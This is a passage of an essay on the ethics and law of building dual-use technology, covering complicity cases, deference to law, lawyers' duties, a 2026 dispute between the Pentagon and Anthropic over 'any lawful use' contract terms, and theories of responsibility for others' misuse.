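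These convictions are in tension with Cox. A supplier can be executed for selling to a customer when he knows what the customer will do, yet an internet company that knows its customers are pirating music owes the record companies nothing. This is partly because Tesch and van Anraat each dealt with a single customer whose plans they knew, according to the courts, while Cox served millions of people it could not identify. The seriousness of the wrong must also matter, since the rule in Cox would protect a provider even if a particular customer told it that he was pirating music.

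International courts still disagree about whether a supplier's knowledge of the crimes should be enough to convict. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, sent supplies to a Bosnian Serb army that was fighting a war and also committing atrocities. In February 2013, appeal judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him of aiding those crimes because he had not specifically directed his help towards them, and the army could have used it for lawful fighting. This gave him much the same protection as the maker of the Betamax. In January 2014, appeal judges at the same tribunal rejected the requirement of specific direction in another case. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, knowledge is not enough to convict most people who assist a crime. They must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A trader like van Anraat,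 who wanted only the money, might therefore have a better defence there than he had in the Dutch courts.

The table compares what each law or court required.

| Law or case | Object | Purpose | Knowledge | Intent | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Agents, toxins and toxic chemicals, listed or not | Decides whether the ban applies | No separate test | The intended use matters | Ban includes equipment designed to spread the agents |
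| EU Regulation 2021/821 | Listed items, and some unlisted ones | Can bring unlisted items under control | Exporters must report a suspect end use they are aware of | Exporter need not intend harm | Special rule for equipment designed for covert surveillance |
| Article 36 | New weapons and methods of warfare | Reviewers consider normal expected use | No test for the supplier | No test for the supplier | Design matters through its effects |
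| *Cox v. Sony* | Services and products that people use to infringe copyright | A substantial lawful use protects a supplier who has not induced infringement | Not enough alone | Required | One of two ways to show intent, along with inducement |
| *Cisco v. Doe* | Alleged custom surveillance system | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Alleged, but not decided |
| Storm's conviction | Money transmitting business | Moving criminal funds, or funds meant to promote crime | Must know the funds are of this kind | Must agree to run the business | Not required |
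| Tesch | Pesticide | Customer used it for murder | Must know the gas is for killing people | Need not want the deaths | Not required |
| Van Anraat | Industrial chemical | Customer used it to make mustard gas | Knew it was for mustard gas | Accepting a considerable chance of its use in war was enough | Not required |

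## If a technology is lawful, is building it acceptable?

The Supreme Court ended the lawsuit against Cisco without deciding whether the company had behaved well, so a company can win in court and still have done wrong. Legality may still have moral weight. If the drone company may lawfully sell its navigation unit at home, the programmer deciding whether to write the code may learn something about what other citizens are willing to allow. How much this should count depends on why the sale is legal.

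### Reasons to defer to the law

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people who share a country disagree about justice, often in good faith, but still need common decisions on many questions. A rescue worker and someone who has lived through a drone attack may never agree on whether civilians should be able to buy drones that nobody can jam. They still need a single rule, because one person's freedom to buy the drones exposes the other to them. A vote in a legislature produces that rule and gives both sides an equal say. Waldron thinks a statute therefore deserves some respect, even from people who believe it is mistaken. A company that ignores the statute gives its own opinion more weight than everyone else's.

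Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, gave an argument that would apply even if everyone agreed about justice. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose the drone company wants to avoid arming a militia but can't tell which foreign buyers are fronts for one, while an export office with access to intelligence reports can. If the office refuses a licence, the company should treat the matter as settled. Weighing the refusal against its own hunch about the buyer would bring back the mistakes that the office's knowledge helps it avoid.

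Raz's argument has to be made case by case, and he denied that people have a general obligation to obey the law. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. People who build new technology are often in a similar position, since they may understand the device long before officials do. But an engineer who is an expert on sensors may know little about militias, and has an interest in making the sale.

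Legislators answer to voters. Residents who dislike the rules on drones can help elect someone who will change them, but they can't vote out a drone company's directors. This difference in accountability is a good reason for a company not to sell what legislators have banned. Some people think it is also a reason for a company not to refuse to build what a government may lawfully use, but that is much more controversial.

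### What a permission leaves open

These arguments support obeying a ban much better than they support doing something because it is legal. Someone who declines to sell a lawful drone does not defy the legislature, as someone who sells a banned one does. It is also legal to write a cruel letter to one's grandparents, but few people would count that as a reason to write one.

It also matters whether anyone decided to allow the technology. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak permission, where no rule forbids an act, from strong permission, where an authority has considered the act and chosen to allow it. Most new technologies have only weak permission. If a legislature has held hearings on precise drones and voted to allow them, the programmer can defer to its judgement, but if it has never discussed them, it has made no judgement to defer to.

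The law often lags behind new technology, and David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society could easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is known, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Courts can be slow too. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that officers who tapped telephone lines without entering the suspects' property had not carried out a search under the Constitution, and it kept that position until 1967. Congress partly filled the gap with a statute in 1934, but by then telephones had been in use for more than half a century. Builders have to decide early, when legislators have had the least time to write laws that could guide them.

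Legal differences between countries are a weaker objection than they seem, because two countries can reasonably settle the same disagreement in different ways, just as they can choose different sides of the road to drive on. But dual-use technology crosses borders. If the company exports its unit, the people most at risk may live elsewhere and have had no representation in the legislature that allowed the sale. Waldron's argument gives them little reason to accept that legislature's decision.

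Laws can also be unjust. In 1970 Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, two employees of the American camera company Polaroid, began a protest after finding that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled where Black people could live and work. The sales were legal in both countries, and South African law required the passbooks. Black South Africans had no vote on that law, so its passage was no evidence that they accepted it. Polaroid ended its business there in 1977, after learning that its distributor had secretly been selling to the government. Polaroid could stop the sales without breaking any law, so its case does not raise the harder question of whether a builder may break an unjust one.

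Legislators often leave an act legal for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. They may lack the time, the votes or the constitutional power to ban it, or think that enforcing a ban would require too much spying on people. A builder who assumes that legislators approve of whatever is legal will therefore sometimes be wrong.

### The lawyer's role

A builder usually learns what is legal from a lawyer, and lawyers disagree about whether they should say anything more. Suppose a man borrowed money from a friend, who trusted him and let the deadline for suing pass. The man can afford to repay the loan but asks a lawyer to help him avoid repaying it. The missed deadline gives him a complete legal defence. Should the lawyer use it?

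In *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986), Stephen Pepper argued on moral grounds that lawyers should generally help with whatever the law allows. The law gives people ways to run their own lives, such as by making contracts and wills, and Pepper thought it good for people to be able to do so. The law is also too complicated for most people to use without help, so he thought full citizenship often depends on having a lawyer. If lawyers refuse to help with lawful plans they consider immoral, they deny their clients something the legislature meant them to have, and an unelected profession ends up deciding what people may do.

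Pepper saw a serious problem with his own view. American lawyers often learn to think of law as a prediction of what courts and officials will do, an idea they associate with Oliver Wendell Holmes. Such a lawyer might tell the drone company that it needs an export licence, but that inspectors rarely check and the fine is small. The client then treats the fine as a business expense, although the legislature meant to forbid unlicensed exports. If the lawyer also says nothing about morality, the client hears no reason to obey except the chance of being caught. As partial remedies, Pepper proposed that lawyers discuss morality with their clients and, in some cases, refuse on grounds of conscience.

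David Luban's reply, *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986), is named after a Greek comedy in which women refuse to sleep with their husbands until they end a war. Luban agreed that autonomy is valuable, but distinguished the value of being free to choose from the value of what someone chooses. We can be glad that a borrower is free to choose without being glad that he cheats his friend, and we needn't help him do it. Luban also denied that lawyers usurp the legislature when they refuse to help with lawful but immoral acts. Friends, employees and business partners regularly refuse in the same way, and societies leave many bad acts legal partly because they can rely on such informal restraints.

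Luban's argument is stronger for most of the decisions a technology company makes. Pepper's is strongest for someone who would otherwise have no access to the law, such as a poor tenant facing eviction in a town with one lawyer. A company with a legal budget can nearly always find another firm, so one lawyer's refusal doesn't make its directors second-class citizens. Pepper's worry would be more serious if every lawyer refused the same unpopular client.

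The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most American states have adopted in some form, take a middle position. Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to use independent judgement and give candid advice, and allows them to refer to moral, economic, social and political factors relevant to the client's situation. According to the official comment, purely technical legal advice can sometimes be inadequate, although a lawyer is not a moral adviser as such. Under other rules, representing clients doesn't mean endorsing their views, and a lawyer may withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. The drone company's lawyer may therefore say, "You can sell this to that buyer, but I think you'd regret it." Saying only the first half would probably not break Rule 2.1, unless candid advice required more.

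Engineers' claim to neutrality resembles the lawyer's but has a different basis. Engineers who claim it usually say that their findings describe the world and that a sensor is equally accurate whoever buys it, whereas Pepper based his claim on what clients are owed. Engineers would find his defence harder to use, because people need lawyers to exercise rights they already have, but nobody has a right to a working drone. Engineers who go on to build the device also add something to the world, while a lawyer who explains a deadline only points out a defence that the legislature created.

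The two professions do share the problem of inductive risk, because a lawyer who is asked whether a sale is legal must often predict what a court would decide, and may be only 70 per cent sure that the court would allow it. The lawyer can give that probability instead of a plain "yes", but a client who wants to make the sale may ignore the 30 per cent chance that it is illegal.

The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. As written, that requires more of an engineer than Rule 2.1 requires of a lawyer.

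### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

In 2026 the US military and the AI company Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the law does. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

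In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place. That autumn the department told the company to remove all of its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* (Gates, 2026) reports that the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered the following January that all of its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

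On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the evening of the 27th to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

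The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause while negotiating safeguards that reportedly cover much the same two uses, although the contract is not public.

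### Not ready, or not right?

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its limits, and they need different answers. One was that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told the department that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. The reliability objection is a claim about the feasibility of using particular models at a particular time, so Anthropic would have to drop it if a later model performed well enough. The department could also check the claim, since it already tested each new Claude model before approving it for use.

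Even so, "not reliable enough" involves the same kind of value judgement as the drone engineer's forecast. If an autonomous weapon picked the wrong target once in 500 attacks, the company might call it unready because of the danger to bystanders, while a general who expected an enemy to send hundreds of drones at once might accept that error rate because human operators would react too slowly. Hegseth had already taken a position on such questions in his January memorandum, where, as Rosen quotes it, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully follow human intentions.

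If this had been Anthropic's only reason, the government could reasonably have replied, as Jeffrey argued about vaccines, that the company should report the error rate and let the department decide what it could tolerate. A warning might then have been enough. Still, manufacturers don't have to supply a product for a use they consider unsafe just because the customer accepts the risk, especially when the risk falls on other people.

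The other reason was moral and mainly concerned surveillance. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. No improvement in Claude would answer that objection, because a system that tracked millions of innocent people without error would be more objectionable than one that kept confusing them. Anthropic also raised a separate concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

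Anthropic also told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law "was not written to address". Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, describes one gap. Government agencies can buy bulk data from commercial brokers that they could not otherwise obtain, including data on people with no connection to any investigation. When officials had to read such records themselves, the size of the task gave people some protection. A model that can read all the records removes that protection, even though the law has not changed.

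The moral position also had a gap, because the limit on surveillance protected only Americans. Rosen notes that neither company's agreement prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. If mass surveillance violates a fundamental right, it is hard to see why that right should depend on citizenship. Anthropic could answer that a government has more power over its own citizens, and that watching them threatens elections and dissent in a way that watching foreigners does not. But that argument is about protecting democracy, and it doesn't explain why foreigners' privacy should get no protection.

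### The case for the government

The government argued that a private supplier should not set limits on lawful military operations. Voters choose the president, and the president and Congress choose who runs the military, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over operational decisions. After the department won in the appeals court, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. People who dislike Hegseth's politics can still see the force of this argument, since they would presumably object if a defence company run by people they despised tried to restrict which lawful orders a president could carry out.

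There was also a practical worry, because commanders need to know before an operation whether they can use their equipment as planned. Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but the department said the episode had made it doubt whether the software would keep working.

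This worry is more serious with an AI model than with a truck, because some of a model's limits come from training. A buyer can read the conditions in a contract, but it's much harder to find out everything a model will decline to do. An army with fifty AI suppliers might also have to learn fifty sets of principles, any of which might change with the next version.

The department also said it did not want to do the things Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes department spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the law already provided the protection Anthropic wanted, and the company only had to trust it.

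That last argument is the weakest, because it supports the opposite conclusion equally well. If the department didn't want to do either thing, it would have given up very little by promising not to. Each side really wanted the power to decide doubtful cases, such as whether a search through purchased location data counts as mass surveillance. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the department's own lawyers would usually decide those cases first, often in secret.

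The department can also rewrite some of the limits that a supplier accepts when it agrees to "any lawful use". Its Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before deployment, but Rosen points out that the directive is internal policy, not a statute. The department could relax it without a vote in Congress, and a weapon that violated the old version might then fall within the clause.

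The argument from democracy is strongest when elected representatives have made a decision. Congress has done so for nuclear weapons, and Huddleston notes that the 2025 defence authorisation act included a provision to preserve "meaningful human control" over launch decisions. She argues that Congress should also decide on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it had debated mass surveillance by AI and voted for it, a supplier that refused to help would have been opposing a considered public judgement, though it might still have been right to refuse. But most of what the department wanted to be free to do was legal only because nobody had forbidden it.

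Declining to sell something is also different from vetoing it. The department could have bought from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The democratic argument is a good reason for the government to buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, but a much weaker reason to punish the supplier for offering them.

### Two lawsuits and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond.

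Lin relied heavily on how officials had behaved. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he treated it as a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The written case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin was not persuaded.

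Lin also found that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth had used. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the evidence showed that it could not change or shut down a model the military was already running. Lin did not require the department to buy Claude. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

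The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

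The second law, from 2018, has a broader definition. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny its use, among other things. The majority held that this definition depends on what a company does, not on its motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". Anthropic repeated that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the department would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape each of them through training.

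The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding about the same few weeks, even though the judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower statute.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress had meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

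Her reading seems more natural, since a supplier that announces a limit before the sale is doing nearly the opposite of sabotage. But the text gives the majority real support, because "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" are very broad. The majority's reading is awkward for careful companies, though, because under it a supplier that trains its product not to help with something, and tells the customer so, may create a national security risk by doing what it said it would do.

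On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the Washington court ruled. For now, military contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and Anthropic can still work with other government agencies.

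### What the judges left undecided

Neither court decided whether Anthropic was right to refuse. Huddleston reports that Lin wrote in her March order that the disputes over surveillance, autonomous weapons and the scope of lawful use were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". In Washington, the majority wrote that the president and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). That ruling addresses who decides for the military, but leaves open whether a particular decision would be wise and whether anyone outside the government has a duty to help carry it out.

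The judges also did not decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be before an army may use it, or whether particular kinds of AI surveillance of Americans would be legal. The second omission matters a great deal for a contract that allows "any lawful use", because the parties agreed to a limit that no court had yet defined. Someone at a company that accepts the clause may one day have to decide whether to build a tool for searching purchased data about millions of people. The department's lawyers will probably say the tool is legal, and they may be right, but no judge or legislator may yet have considered whether it should be.

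## When is a builder morally responsible for what others do with the technology?

A programmer who builds a tool for searching data about millions of people may never search for anyone. Officials will choose whose records to open, and the programmer can say that the officials alone are responsible for any wrong they do. The drone company's programmer could say the same about a stranger who flies explosives through a window. The stranger is an intervening agent, a person whose free choice comes between the builder's act and the harm.

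### Does the user's free choice break the chain?

A rule in English and American criminal law seems to support this defence. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams's description of it. A sane adult who knowingly commits a crime, without pressure from the person whose earlier act led up to it, "replaces him as the responsible actor". People see the criminal's choice as breaking "the moral connection" between the earlier act and the harm. The law still punishes many people who help criminals, but under separate rules about accomplices.

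The rule has some appeal because it treats people as responsible for what they do. If a man stabs his neighbour, blaming the shop that sold him the knife seems to ignore that he chose to do it.

Blomberg thinks the rule is wrong about morality and compares two murders. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing the shot has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer tells a violent man called Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer wants Omar to take revenge and knows there is an 80 per cent chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the urge but freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in the second case, yet Stringer seems as much to blame for the death as in the first.

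The argument starts from how little anyone controls directly. Stringer controls his finger when he shoots and his tongue when he speaks to Omar, and what happens next depends on the rest of the world. We blame him for the shooting because he foresaw and intended that moving his finger would lead to a death. He foresaw and intended the same result when he spoke to Omar. If that can make him responsible for what a bullet does, it is hard to see why it can't make him responsible for what Omar does.

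Unlike a gun, Omar is also to blame, but his guilt doesn't reduce Stringer's. Blomberg rejects the "pie model", on which the people involved in a wrong share a fixed amount of blame. Two people who commit a murder together are not each half as guilty as someone who commits one alone.

The legal rule may still be a good one for courts, which can seldom be sure what a person expected a stranger to do, but builders judging their own responsibility know what they expected.

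Blomberg's argument is about people who intend the harm, and few builders do. Blomberg finds it plausible, without arguing for it in detail, that reckless or negligent people can also be responsible for another person's wrong, though not fully to blame. So for most builders, the user's free choice still matters, because it usually makes the harm harder to predict. A drone's programmer knows much more about how the drone will behave in a crosswind than about what a stranger will do with it.

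### Foreseeable misuse

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, hold builders responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, whether or not the builders foresaw them. This is the knowledge condition for moral responsibility, applied to builders. They point out that someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

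Trusilo and Danks apply this to companies that make AI for civilian purposes, and leave out companies that set out to build military systems. They think armies and armed groups will obviously use civilian AI. For example, the software company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that used an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war.

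Foreseeability gives a builder a reason to consider misuse, but it can't determine how much blame the builder deserves. A company that sells millions of hammers can be almost certain that somebody will hit somebody with one, yet nobody blames the company. Hammer makers seem innocent because an attacker without a hammer could pick up a brick, each attack hurts few people, and no reasonable precaution would stop it. Trusilo and Danks reject the comparison with hammers because AI can improve so many other technologies at once, from designing missiles to analysing sensor data. That may be true, but it doesn't show that misuse of AI is more foreseeable.

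Using a technology in war is not always wrong. If a country uses a civilian company's software to defend itself lawfully against an invasion, the company may share responsibility for that use without deserving blame.

Trusilo and Danks call the developer's responsibility *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something defeats it. They propose three measures that could reduce or even eliminate it:

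- **Capability testing.** Panels of experts and non-experts try the system on the same tasks. If college students who use it can plan an attack about as well as experienced commanders, it gives untrained people a dangerous amount of help.
- **Watermarking.** Developers hide marks in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in what it produces. Investigators can then trace a misused model, or its output, back to the developer.
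- **Monitoring and reporting.** Companies watch for misuse and share what they find through a reporting system run by the government.

In one example, activists report a disinformation campaign aimed at an election. A company recognises its hidden watermark in the material, changes the model or restricts access to it, and adds the case to its future tests.

A company that did all this would have a good answer to the charge that it didn't care. If a criminal defeated sensible precautions in a way nobody could have expected, the company might deserve no blame. But testing excuses a company only if it acts on the results. A company that released its model after learning that it could turn students into competent attackers would be more to blame than one that had made an honest mistake.

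The other measures mostly help after misuse has begun. A mark in the weights is useful only if investigators can obtain the model, and Trusilo and Danks acknowledge that people can strip marks from its output. A developer that has published the weights can't restrict copies people have already downloaded. Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy. Trusilo and Danks dismiss this objection because companies already make money from users' data, but that practice is a poor justification for further intrusion.

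### When the builder knows the customer

Expecting that some stranger will misuse a product is different from knowing that a particular customer plans to. Suppose a militia that has already decided to attack ambulances asks the drone company to adapt its unit to follow them. The company can hardly say that the militia's free choice came between its work and the harm, because the militia made that choice before the company did the work.

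Courts treat tailoring as evidence of intent, but tailoring also changes what the builder contributes. The standard unit helps both rescuers and attackers, while the ambulance feature solves a problem only the attackers have.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, one of the fullest accounts of complicity, the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin (2013) distinguish accomplices, who contribute to a wrong, from co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong itself. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, applies this distinction to builders. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may not deserve any blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. One could argue that the consultants are only accomplices, since the police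 do the tracking, but they would still bear much more responsibility than the researcher.

A company can also become complicit after an innocent sale. Suppose the company sells fifty units to a foreign rescue service, and a journalist then finds one in the ruins of an apartment block. If the company made reasonable checks, it may not be to blame for the sale. But if the customer asks for a routine software update the next month and the company sends it without asking questions, it can't plead ignorance again.

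Lepora and Goodin examine a much harder case of continued support. During and after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than two million people fled the country. Many of the killers fled with them, took control of refugee camps and used the civilians as a shield. The United Nations refugee agency relied on the militias' leaders to list the people who needed food, so the leaders could easily divert it. Aid organisations knew what was happening. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people". Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations were complicit in the abuse of the refugees, although they were saving lives and did not want to help the militias.

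### Should scientists hold back?

Scientists often argue that inquiry should be free and that only the people who apply its results should face moral judgement. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, calls this defence the "scientific firewall" and rejects it.

Good arguments support the firewall between basic research and its uses. Governments have often chosen badly when deciding which questions scientists may ask, and a basic discovery can have uses that nobody predicts. Wondering how nature works also seems to be a matter of personal conscience.

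Koepsell accepts much of this and does not want officials closely supervising scientists. But people can still be judged morally for unregulated conduct. A lawyer's lie, for example, may injure nobody and still be a reason not to trust the lawyer. Scientists already accept limits on experiments that endanger participants. Koepsell asks why their duties should end with participants when an experiment could endanger everyone else, and argues that scientists have a personal duty of restraint.

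His main example is smallpox. The last natural case was in 1977, and humans are the virus's only natural host, so destroying the remaining laboratory stocks might have ended the disease for good. The United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples, officially for research, and the Soviet Union produced the virus in bulk as a weapon. In 1999 the two governments that held the stocks were close to destroying them, but some scientists objected and President Bill Clinton sided with them. American researchers then tried to show that the virus was useful by infecting monkeys with massive doses. Nearly all the monkeys died without developing the human form of the disease, though a couple came close.

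Koepsell thinks the argument for keeping the virus is circular. Scientists said they needed it to prepare for an attack, but an attack was possible only because people had kept the virus. He blames both the scientists who argued for keeping it and the governments.

Other researchers defend keeping the stocks. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* argues that work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests needs live natural strains, because a virus reconstructed in a laboratory may behave differently. Destroying the stocks would also give less protection than Koepsell hoped, because someone might be able to remake the virus. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. But keeping the virus has also been dangerous. In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer who worked in the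 same building.

People often defend dangerous research by saying that somebody will make the discovery eventually. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because it would justify research into anything. He proposes a test, with each quantity on a scale of up to 100. Let R be the risk, L the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the thing, and P the potential benefit of investigating it now. A scientist can justify the research only if

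L + P > R.

For smallpox he sets L at 70, P at 10 and R at 90. The left side comes to 80, so the research fails the test. He also applies the test to ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches and destroys nearly all life. With L at 99, P at 0 and R at 100, that research also fails, though narrowly.

Koepsell's calculation is crude, as he says himself. It adds a likelihood to a benefit, although the two have no common unit. If L for ice-nine rose to 100 and P to 1, a scientist could justify making a substance that would freeze the oceans, mainly because somebody else was certain to make it. This reasoning is close to the fallacy Koepsell set out to refute. The replaceability argument also depends on whether inevitability can justify anything.

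His more modest practical advice is that scientists should at least refrain from spreading knowledge of sufficiently deadly subjects, even if they may think about the theory. *The past and future of RRI* describes how the sixteenth-century mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia tried this. He burned his papers on the flight of cannonballs because he thought it wrong to perfect an art that Christians used against each other. He published a few years later, when Turkish armies threatened Vienna and Italy. He had changed his mind about who would use the theory, although his readers could still use it against one another.

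The firewall between research and its application works best when the research consists of thinking and calculating, and works badly when the experiment itself makes something dangerous. Australian scientists added a mouse gene to the mousepox virus and found that the new virus could kill vaccinated mice. Anyone who repeated the experiment with smallpox would have a deadly virus in the laboratory before anybody applied the result.

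In 2005 an international group of science academies told scientists to refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind", according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. This rule forbids very little, because even dangerous research usually has some benefit. Koepsell gives the example of ice-nine, a fictional substance that could freeze the world's oceans but would also let people skate in summer. The academies also told scientists to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work. This is more useful because it also applies to research that has benefits.

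### Taking part without making a difference

Many builders contribute so little that the harm would have been the same without them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that they can still be accountable for all of it. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which hundreds of aircraft created a firestorm. No single aircraft made much difference to the raid, yet members of the crews felt accountable for what they had done together.

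Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Collins and de Haan (2021) quote in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, anyone who intentionally participates in what others do is accountable for the whole harm, "independently of the actual difference" they make. People participate when they do their own part in what they see as a shared project. On this view, if three hundred programmers knowingly work together on a militia's weapon, none of them can escape accountability by pointing out that the other 299 would have finished it.

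The opposing view is that an accomplice must contribute something to the wrong, or at least do something that might contribute to it. Mellema holds a version of this view in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016), and so do Lepora and Goodin. Lepora and Goodin think Kutz conflates participating in a project with contributing to it from outside. If you give money to a Boy Scout at your door, they write, you contribute to his troop's project without joining the troop. A company that sells chips to a militia for a profit may not see itself as sharing in a project. It can still be complicit if it knows, or should know, that it is helping the militia do wrong, but Kutz's principle alone might not count it as complicit.

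The causal view can also explain much of the Dresden case. Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what people could expect beforehand. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment, none of them made a difference, but each would have if the other three guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin therefore call each shot a potentially essential contribution. In an ordinary bombing raid, each aircraft will also usually kill some people who would otherwise have survived. The two views differ most when a contribution is almost certainly redundant. The causal view gives such a contribution little weight, while Kutz still holds the person accountable for the whole outcome.

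Critics think Kutz's principle spreads accountability too widely. Collins and de Haan imagine three siblings who want to protect the youngest child in the family from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the eldest beats him up, which the others did not expect and would not have wanted. Collins and de Haan read Kutz as holding all three accountable for the beating, though to different degrees.

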